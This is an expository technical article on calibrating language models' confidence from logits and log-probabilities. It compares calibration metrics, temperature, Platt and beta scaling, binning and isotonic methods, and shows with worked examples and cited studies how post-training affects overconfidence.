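# Calibrating a language model's confidence from its output logits: cost, access and limits compared with fine-tuning

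## Confidence, calibration and levels of access to a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Along with an answer, it can supply a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the answer is correct. This number is often too high. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of those it rated 100.

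Miscalibration matters once someone acts on the model's confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being correct is above 90%. If the true probability is 95%, the model gains half a point per question on average; if it is 80%, the model loses a full point and should have abstained every time. The same calculation applies to deciding when to pass a question to a human reviewer. Miscalibration also distorts the choice between two models' answers, because an overconfident model will be chosen too often. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) argues on these grounds for a real probability of correctness over an abstract uncertainty score, because a score with a threshold can trigger abstention but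 can't be used to calculate expected gains and losses.

A user can improve a model's confidence estimates by fitting a small function to its output scores after training, without changing the model, or by training the model further until its confidence matches its accuracy. The methods available to the user depend on how much of the model's output they can see.

### From logits to a confidence

At each step the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score and can be any real number. The softmax function turns a set of logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

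$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The logarithm of $p_k$ is the token's log-probability, or logprob. A commercial interface (an API) may return the model's scores in this form. For a multiple-choice question, only the scores for the option letters are needed. Logits of 6, 3, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D give probabilities of about 0.944, 0.047, 0.006 and 0.002, and A has a log-probability of −0.057.

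Logits of 5, 2, 0 and −1 would have given the same probabilities, because a constant added to all the logits cancels in the fraction. Log-probabilities lose only that constant, apart from some rounding when a prediction is extremely confident. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loss matters for image classifiers in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 calibration experiments. Corrections fitted on log-probabilities never did significantly worse than those fitted on logits. They did not test language models, though the algebra is the same. The algebra requires the log-probabilities of all the options, and an API that returns only the top few may leave some out.

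The most direct measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option, 0.944 in the example. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition in its study of the overconfidence that models often acquire in post-training.

A written answer has many tokens, and its total probability is the product of theirs, which shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35; fifty give 0.005, although no single token was more doubtful. The usual repair is to average the log-probabilities over the $L$ tokens of the answer:

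$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_l$ the $l$-th token. Exponentiating this average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.9 in both cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) lists as its advantages that it is bounded and easy to interpret; its reciprocal, perplexity, has no upper bound. Neither of them is a probability of being right, however. They measure how predictable the wording was, and a familiar falsehood can be very predictable.

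Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of the token "True", known as P(True).

Verbalised confidence is a number the model writes when prompted, rather than one computed from the scores. Dai and Wang found that the six models each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and that each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Stated confidence also depends on the format of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) with three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a correct answer gained 1 point and an error lost 2. The rank correlations between formats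 ran from −0.07 to 0.25, well below the 0.60 the researchers had set as the minimum for a stable signal. Of 15,000 numerical responses, 13,121 were 90 or more, and in over a quarter of those cases the same model chose to pass when errors carried a penalty. Larger models may well be more consistent.

Finally, one can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. For free text, one must first group the answers by meaning. Ten samples require ten generations and give a confidence only in steps of a tenth.

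### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence is calibrated if, among all answers that receive confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ is correct:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

This must hold at every value of $c$ that occurs. Discrimination, a different property, is how well the confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, regardless of its absolute level.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. If a model is right on 80% of questions and states 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Berta and colleagues point out that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to replace its predictions with the base rate. A model that gives 0.52 to every correct answer and 0.51 to every wrong one discriminates perfectly,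 since a threshold between the two values catches every error, but nobody should read 0.52 as the probability that an answer is correct.

### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It requires sorting $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its share $n_b/N$ of the answers:

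$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

With 200 invented answers in five bins, the calculation looks like this:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 |
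| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.030 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.135. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence for the same bins, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

Merging the two lowest bins lowers the ECE to 0.115 although no answer has changed, because the merged bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.60 and the two errors cancel. Binning also affects the ECE on real data, especially when the confidences are clustered. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. Rankings seem to depend less on binning than absolute values do. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports ECEs between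 0.133 and 0.156 for one set of confidences under five binning rules, but the original confidences and two corrected versions ranked in the same order under all five. Even so, Berta and colleagues refuse to rank methods by ECE, because binned estimates favour corrections that themselves use binning, and because a correction can lower the ECE while making the predictions worse overall. Comparing ECEs from different papers is therefore unreliable.

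The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the opening case, where the model states 95% confidence and gets 80 out of 100 right, the Brier score is 0.1825. If the model had stated 80% throughout, the score would have been 0.16. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap. No other constant scores below 0.16, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated number is the true probability. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but it becomes infinite after a single wrong answer at 100%. This is a realistic risk, since Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68% of questions in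 Dai and Wang's tests.

To go below 0.16, the confidences have to differ between right and wrong answers. A standard decomposition makes this explicit:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, a close relative of ECE. Resolution is the spread of the bins' accuracies around the overall accuracy $\bar{y}$, and larger is better. Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, which no change in the confidences can alter. (The equation is exact when all answers in a bin share one confidence.)

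Results from Ghosh and colleagues show why all these terms are useful. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.037, clearly better than the 0.070 for agreement among ten samples. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). A constant confidence of 28% would have had a Brier score of about 0.202. Verbalised confidence had a low ECE largely because, once calibrated, it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never went above 0.50.

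The usual measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random confidences give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so inflating all of them by the same amount leaves it unchanged. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2 reached 0.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.79. Although Gemini was overconfident, its stated confidence still gave a fair amount of information about which answers were right.

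### Four levels of access

A user's options for calibrating a model's confidence depend on the access its owner provides. Each level of access in the table includes all the levels above it.

| Level | What the user can read | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The reply | Verbalised confidence; agreement among samples; a separate model or classifier that scores the reply |
| Top-k log-probabilities | Log-probabilities of the k likeliest tokens at each step | Probability of the chosen option; average token probability; P(True); a fitted correction, as long as the options fall within the top k |
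| Full logits | The score of every token at every step | Fitted corrections with no option missing; measures over the whole vocabulary |
| Weights and hidden states | Everything the model computes, including the internal vectors behind its logits | Classifiers that read the internal vectors; further training by examples or by reward |

Many commercial APIs return only text, but there are still ways to estimate confidence besides asking the model how sure it is. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on the responses of seven language models to predict whether a response is correct, and it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the same seven. Mbacke and colleagues trained a simple classifier that also considers whether the model got similar questions right before. Both approaches need answers already marked right or wrong, as does fitting a function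 that maps a verbalised confidence of 95 to, say, 0.85. Such a function is a form of post-hoc calibration because it corrects the confidence after training, but it is not logit-only calibration, which uses the logits or log-probabilities.

P(True) is hard to place in the scheme. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), lists it among the methods that need only text, but it uses the probability of the token "True", which the text doesn't include. With text alone, one can only ask for the verdict repeatedly and count the answers. Training doesn't match the last row exactly either, because some vendors fine-tune a model on a customer's data without handing over the weights.

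Papers label these levels of access inconsistently. Kang and colleagues use "black-box" for text only, "gray-box" for token probabilities or logits, and "white-box" for internal states. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs*, likewise class temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one fitted number) as a gray-box method, and *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) makes similar distinctions. But Berta and colleagues call a model black-box if it returns probabilities, and Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, use the term for a model whose complete token logits they can read. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* classes any method that needs token probabilities as "white-box", so averaging the token probabilities of an answer is a gray-box method in one paper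 and a white-box method in another. "Black-box" alone can mean either text-only access or access to log-probabilities, and logit-only calibration is possible only with the latter.

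## How a function of the logits works and what it can change

All logit-only corrections follow much the same procedure. The user runs the model on a calibration set of questions with known answers and records its logits. The user then chooses a family of functions and finds the one that minimises a loss on that set. That function converts the logits for each new question into a confidence. The methods differ mainly in how flexible the family is, and more flexible families fit noise more easily.

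### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made temperature scaling the standard correction for neural networks. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. Raising the temperature above 1 moves the probabilities towards $1/K$ for each of the $K$ options, while lowering it below 1 moves the top option's probability towards 1.

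The fit chooses the $T$ that minimises the average log loss on the calibration set, where $k_i$ is the correct option for question $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{k_i}(T)$$

A simple case can be solved by hand. Take 100 two-option questions, and suppose that on each one the chosen option's logit is 3 higher than the other's. The model's confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-3}) = 0.953$ every time. Suppose 80 of the answers are correct. After scaling, all the answers still share one confidence, $c = 1/(1+e^{-3/T})$, and the loss is

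$$\mathcal{L} = -0.8\log c - 0.2\log(1-c)$$

Its derivative is zero when $0.8/c = 0.2/(1-c)$, which gives $c = 0.8$. The temperature that produces this confidence satisfies $3/T = \ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, so $T = 3/\ln 4 = 2.16$. The log loss falls from 0.649 to 0.500 and the Brier score from 0.183 to 0.160.

With real data the margins vary and there is no such formula, but the best temperature is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is convex in $\beta = 1/T$, because its second derivative is an average of variances and can't be negative. The loss therefore has no false minima, and repeatedly halving an interval will find the best value. In the example, $\beta = 1$ gives a confidence of 0.953 and 0.5 gives 0.818, both too high, while 0.25 gives 0.679 and 0.375 gives 0.755, both too low. The search converges to 0.462, which is 1/2.16. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature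 in about ten steps with a different solver.

Mattei and Loureiro show that the fitted temperature makes the observed log loss equal the log loss expected if the scaled probabilities were true. When the margins vary, this doesn't necessarily make average confidence equal accuracy. They also describe an alternative, expectation consistency, which chooses $T$ so that average confidence equals accuracy.

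Fitting only one parameter leaves little room for overfitting, but it can still fail when the calibration set is small. If the model answers every calibration question correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and calibration makes the model completely certain. A model with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of answering every question in a 20-question set correctly. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1, or adding slight regularisation.

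Temperature scaling also cannot bring the confidence in the chosen option below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of options. With two options, if only 40 of the 100 answers had been correct, the best temperature would have been infinite and the confidence 0.5, still ten percentage points too high.

### Platt scaling and beta calibration

The other methods are easiest to apply to a single score per answer, with a mark for right or wrong as the target. For the chosen option's probability $p$, a natural score is the log-odds, $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept to it:

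$$c = \sigma(a s + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is logistic regression with one input, fitted by minimising the log loss over the right/wrong marks. On two-option questions, setting $b = 0$ gives temperature scaling with $a = 1/T$. A negative intercept $b$ can take the confidence below 0.5, which is the floor under temperature scaling.

Platt scaling is exactly right if the scores $s$ of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same variance $v$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an answer is correct are then a linear function of $s$ with slope $(\mu_1-\mu_0)/v$. If the variances differ, the log-odds also include an $s^2$ term. Quadratic scaling, a three-parameter version with that term, was among the best methods in Berta and colleagues' benchmark for two-class problems.

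When Platt scaling is applied to the log-odds of a probability $p$, setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ leaves the probability unchanged. The widely used scikit-learn library applies it to $p$ itself. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that a logistic curve in $p$ can't reproduce the identity function, so it will distort confidences that were already correct.

Beta calibration uses separate slopes for the two ends of the scale:

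$$c = \sigma\bigl(a\log p - b\log(1-p) + d\bigr), \qquad a, b \ge 0$$

Beta calibration has three parameters and also minimises log loss. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes it as logistic regression with two inputs, $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$, derived by assuming that the scores follow beta distributions instead of normal ones. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that its special cases include Platt scaling (when $a = b$) and temperature scaling (when $a = b$ and $d = 0$). Its curve can be S-shaped or, as *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) mentions, an inverted S, which is steep at the ends and flat in the middle.

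The extra flexibility may help little for a language model whose confidence is nearly always high. If almost every $p$ is above 0.9, then $\log p$ lies between −0.105 and 0, so $a$ barely affects the result and is hard to estimate from the data. The fit is then close to a two-parameter one.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning sorts the calibration answers into bins by confidence and replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy, without using a formula. Each bin has one parameter, its accuracy, which is the value that minimises the squared error within the bin. The bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of answers.

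In the earlier example of 200 invented answers, the five bins, from lowest confidence to highest, had accuracies of 0.65, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80, and these become the new confidences. The ECE on the same 200 answers drops from 0.135 to zero. This is guaranteed, because each bin's new confidence is its accuracy on those answers, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the new confidences will be on other answers. An accuracy of 0.65 from 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.11, so the difference between the two lowest bins could well be noise. Even so, the correction gives answers the model rated at 0.55 more confidence than those it rated at 0.65.

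Isotonic regression forbids such reversals. It finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error, and does so by a simple procedure:

1. Sort the answers by confidence, and give each the value 1 if it was correct and 0 if not.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two into a block and give both their average.
3. Repeat, merging whole blocks where necessary, until the values never decrease.

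The procedure merges the lowest two of the five bins into a block at 0.60 and leaves the others unchanged. For five single answers with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The data determine the number of blocks and their boundaries, so the number of parameters isn't fixed in advance and can grow with the calibration set.

The second example also shows how isotonic regression overfits. It assigned a confidence of exactly 1 because the two highest-rated answers happened to be correct, and a single later error at that confidence would make the log loss infinite. In Berta and colleagues' 832 experiments on two-class tabular data, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 0.002 on average but raised the log loss by 0.16, although the margins of error were about as large as the effects. Histogram binning with equally filled bins reduced the ECE more than any of the other 18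 methods but had the worst average Brier score.

| Method | Parameters | Loss minimised | Tendency to overfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Log loss | Low, unless the calibration set has no errors |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Log loss | Low |
| Beta calibration | 3 | Log loss | Low to moderate; one slope may be poorly determined |
| Histogram binning | One per bin | Squared error | High when bins hold few answers |
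| Isotonic regression | One per block, set by the data | Squared error | High on small calibration sets |

Guo and colleagues also tested two extensions of temperature scaling that have more parameters. Vector scaling gives each option its own multiplier and offset, so it has $2K$ parameters for $K$ options, or 8 for four options. Matrix scaling computes each option's new logit from all the original logits and has $K^2 + K$ parameters, or 20 for four options. With four options, either method could correct a constant preference for the letter A. With 100 image classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and in one of their tests it raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.3%.

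Performance depends on regularization as well as the number of parameters. In Berta and colleagues' multiclass benchmarks, matrix scaling performed best on average when it included a penalty that depends on the number of classes and calibration examples. Without the penalty, it barely improved on a single temperature.

### What the logits do not contain

In the worked example, temperature scaling brought confidence to 80%, equal to accuracy. Suppose half of the questions came from a topic on which the model is right 95% of the time, and half from one on which it is right 65% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 80% and the margin is still 3 on every question, so the fitted temperature is still 2.16. The confidences remain calibrated, but every answer has a confidence of 80%, whichever topic it belongs to.

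A method that could distinguish the topics would assign confidences of 0.95 and 0.65. Its Brier score would be the average of $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ and $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$, which is 0.1375, compared with 0.160 for the scaled model. The Brier score equals uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution, and the two methods differ only in resolution. Uncertainty is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ for both, and reliability is zero for both because both are calibrated. Resolution, the variance of accuracy across the stated confidences, is zero for the scaled model. For the method that distinguishes the topics, it equals the variance of accuracy between them, which is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ because each topic's accuracy is 15 points from the average.

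The same argument applies to any function. Let $S$ be the scores a correction uses, $Y$ the outcome (1 if correct), and $\pi(S)$ the true chance of being correct given those scores. For any function $g$,

$$E\bigl[(g(S)-Y)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(g(S)-\pi(S))^2\bigr] + E\bigl[\pi(S)(1-\pi(S))\bigr]$$

The cross term vanishes because $Y$ averages $\pi(S)$ at each value of $S$. A perfect fit makes the first term zero. The second term doesn't contain $g$, so no choice of function can reduce it. If $A$ is the accuracy given both the scores and the topic, the second term splits further:

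$$E\bigl[\pi(S)(1-\pi(S))\bigr] = E\bigl[A(1-A)\bigr] + E\bigl[\text{Var}(A \mid S)\bigr]$$

In the example, this gives $0.16 = 0.1375 + 0.0225$. Berta and colleagues state the general version for proper scoring rules. They call the second term of the first equation the refinement error. A post-hoc function can never lower this error. A one-to-one function leaves it unchanged, and a function that merges different scores may raise it.

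The loss can be large. The scoring rule from the opening section rewards answering only when confidence is above 90%, so the scaled model abstains on every question. A model that could tell the topics apart would answer the easier half and gain half a point on each of those questions.

Using a temperature of 1.02 for the easier topic and 4.85 for the harder one would solve the problem, but that requires knowing the topic, which can't be determined from the logits in this example. Real topics will often differ somewhat in their margins or in the scores of the other options. A function of the logits can then recover part of the 0.0225, but how much has to be measured.

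*Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* (Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues, 2022) studies a real case of missing information. In the systems it tests, one component retrieves documents and another, the reader, extracts an answer from them. The reader can assign high confidence to an answer from an irrelevant document. Scaling only the reader's scores reduced one system's ECE from 55% to 47%, while fitting temperatures for both components together reduced it to 4%. Missing information can't fully explain the 47%, because even a constant confidence can reach an ECE of zero. A single temperature on the reader's scores was evidently also the wrong form of correction.

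### Which answers and rankings stay the same

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which keeps their order, so it never changes the chosen option or the accuracy. Platt scaling, beta calibration and the two binning methods also leave the answer unchanged when applied, as above, to a single confidence score. Guo and colleagues describe applying the binning methods to each option separately and then choosing the option with the highest corrected score. This can change the answer, and in their tests it tended to reduce accuracy.

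Any strictly increasing function of a single score preserves the ranking of the questions, so Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change AUROC. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can change it because they create ties, and histogram binning can also reverse the order of whole bins. Centred isotonic regression avoids most of the ties by drawing straight lines between the centres of the blocks.

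On two-option questions, temperature scaling is also a strictly increasing function of one score, the margin. With more options it isn't. Take two questions with four options each:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.891 | 0.623 |
| 2, 0, −20, −20 | 0.881 | 0.731 |

The first question ranks higher before scaling and lower afterwards. The reason is visible when the top option's probability is written in terms of the gaps between its logit and the others:

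$$\frac{1}{p_{\max}(T)} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-(z_{\max}-z_j)/T}$$

Raising $T$ increases every term in the sum except the top option's, which stays at 1. In the first question, the terms for all three other options grow, while in the second, only one of them is large enough to matter and the other two remain negligible. The order of the two questions by confidence therefore reverses at a temperature of only 1.09. This means temperature scaling can raise or lower AUROC on questions with three or more options.

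A user who wants to keep the ranking can divide the log-odds of the chosen option by $T$ instead of dividing all the logits. At $T = 2$ this gives 0.741 and 0.731, in the original order. Papers call both versions temperature scaling, but the two versions give the same result only when there are two options.

The same formula shows that raising $T$ lowers the confidence on every question (unless all the options are tied). A single temperature therefore can't lower confidence in a subject where the model is overconfident and raise it in another where it is underconfident. Mattei and Loureiro give a stronger result, that a higher temperature spreads out the distribution over options by nearly any reasonable measure, including entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty.

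### Log-probabilities and missing options

Temperature scaling works as well on log-probabilities as on logits, because dividing by $T$ also divides the constant by which the two differ, and it still cancels in the softmax. In terms of the original probabilities,

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1/T}}$$

so a temperature of 2 amounts to taking square roots and rescaling them to add up to 1. For vector and matrix scaling the constant doesn't cancel, because each option has its own multiplier. This turned out to favour log-probabilities. With 1,000 image classes, Berta and colleagues found that vector scaling fitted on raw logits never improved on the uncorrected model, while the same method fitted on log-probabilities did much better.

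The formula's sum must include every option. If an API returns only the top $k$ tokens and all the option letters are among them, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 gives the same result as a softmax over their logits. If an option is missing, its probability lies between zero and that of the least likely token returned.

Suppose the API returns only the five most likely tokens. A has a probability of 0.90 and B has 0.06. The other three tokens aren't answer options, and the least likely of them has a probability of 0.005. C and D are missing, so each has at most 0.005. Before scaling, A's share among the four options is between 0.928 and 0.938. At $T = 2$, the range widens to 0.71 to 0.79, because scaling takes the square root of each probability, which raises small probabilities relative to large ones. The missing options therefore matter more when a model needs a stronger correction.

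Temperature scaling over the whole vocabulary can't be done reliably with so few tokens, because the result depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. In the same example, the tokens outside the top five have a total probability of 0.017. If four tokens share it equally, A's probability at $T = 2$ is 0.55. If it is spread evenly over the rest of a 100,000-token vocabulary, A's probability is 0.02.

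Truncation also makes the fitted temperature too low if questions are dropped when the correct option is missing from the top $k$. The log loss on these questions is unknown, but the model has necessarily answered them wrongly, so dropping them makes it look more accurate than it is. Dhuliawala and colleagues' systems have a related restriction by design. They compute probabilities over a limited set of candidate answers, so the probabilities are conditional on the right answer being in that set.

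Platt scaling, beta calibration, histogram binning and isotonic regression avoid these problems if they use only the chosen option's probability and a label for whether that option was correct. The chosen option is the most likely one, and its log-probability is enough if the API returns it. Used this way, the methods ignore the information in the other options' scores.

### What the theory proves about one temperature

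Guo and colleagues were surprised that temperature scaling, which has one parameter, did so well against methods with thousands. Mattei and Loureiro offer two partial explanations. The first is that if one wants to change the entropy of the model's distribution over a question's options to a given value, the closest distribution with that entropy is a temperature-scaled version of the original. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and the result requires a single most likely option and no option with zero probability. Temperature scaling is therefore the smallest possible repair if the model's only fault is the amount of uncertainty it expresses, which the theorem doesn't establish.

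Their other result is about corrections of the form $Wz + b$, with a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$. This family includes temperature, vector and matrix scaling. They prove that if such a correction keeps the top option the same for every possible set of logits, it must have the form

$$W = \beta I + \mathbf{1}\alpha^{\top}, \qquad b = \gamma\mathbf{1}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones. The terms with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ add the same number to every logit, so the softmax removes them and only the temperature $1/\beta$ remains. Anyone who wants more flexibility without changing answers has to use a nonlinear correction. One example, which Dhuliawala and colleagues tested, is a small network that computes a separate temperature for each question from its logits. The condition "for every possible set of logits" is a strong one, though. A fitted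 vector scaling may well leave all the answers in a particular dataset unchanged.

For written answers, the usual practice is to apply the temperature separately at each token. This differs from applying it to the probabilities of whole answers, which would require a sum over every possible text. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example. The first token is almost a coin flip, 51% to 49%. After the likelier token, the second is again 51% to 49%, but after the other it is 99% certain. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 should reduce the uncertainty about the whole sequence, yet its entropy rises from 1.053 to 1.077 because the lower temperature favours the first token that leads to more uncertainty later. For written answers, it is therefore safer to compute one score, such as the average log-probability, and correct that.

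There are also proven cases where no temperature works. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, consider a classifier that has fitted all its training examples with a wide margin, on data where some classes overlap. In the overlap, the same input may belong to either of two classes. They even allow the temperature to be chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities. The remaining error, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence from those probabilities, is still at least of the order of

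$$\left(1-\alpha-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)\log k$$

for $k$ classes, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. Guessing uniformly at random gives an error that grows at the same rate.

For example, suppose the truth is A or B with equal probability, and the model's logits for A to D are 6, 0, 0 and 0. A temperature of 5.46 gives A its correct probability of 0.5, but B, C and D then get 0.167 each, when they should get 0.5, 0 and 0. No temperature can give them different probabilities, because their logits are equal. The confidence in the chosen answer, A, is still correct. Chidambaram and Ge's theorem is about the whole distribution over options, so someone who needs only the probability that the chosen answer is right may lose much less than the formula suggests. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit to the training data, which seems doubtful for a language model after pre-training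 but could hold after many passes of fine-tuning on a small dataset.

Chidambaram and Ge's experiment with two overlapping classes of synthetic data is less convincing than their proofs. When the classes overlapped almost completely, the temperature-scaled classifier had an ECE of 0.47 and a log loss of 4.30. But an infinite temperature would have assigned 0.5 to both classes on every example, giving a log loss of 0.693 and an ECE near zero. The fitting routine must have stopped far from the best temperature, so these results don't show a limit of temperature scaling itself.

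## Experiments with temperature scaling, with and without labels

### Overconfidence after post-training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and to prefer some answers over others, which often makes it overconfident. *BaseCal* (Tan et al., 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The base model had an ECE of 4.4%, compared with 21.2% for the instruction-tuned model.

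A likely reason is that the two kinds of training reward different things. Pre-training minimises log loss on the next token. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model that is unsure between two continuations does best by giving each its true probability. Reinforcement learning rewards the answer itself. Suppose answer A earns a reward of 1 in 70% of similar cases, and answer B earns it in the other 30%. A model that chooses A with probability $q$ then has an expected reward of

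$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$, so the model should give A all the probability even though A is right only 70% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the base model, which keeps $q$ below 1.

In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured overconfidence after each of three successive stages of post-training, using versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B released by the Allen Institute for AI. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is rewarded when an automatic check finds its answer correct. They tested the models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams.

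| Training so far | ECE | ECE after scaling | Brier score | Brier score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 25.2% | 6.0% | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO added about ten points of ECE, and RLVR added almost nothing. The "after scaling" columns show the effect of a single temperature fitted without labels by DACA, a method explained later in this section. The three scaled models have nearly the same Brier score, so a single temperature was enough to undo most of what DPO did to the confidences on these questions.

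Base models aren't always well calibrated either. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples. It became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama-3-8B still had an ECE of 9.5% on MedMCQA, though this was better than the 16% to 23% of three post-trained versions.

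### One temperature after reinforcement learning

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward. The model's calibration looked very poor, but dividing its logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three separate evaluations.

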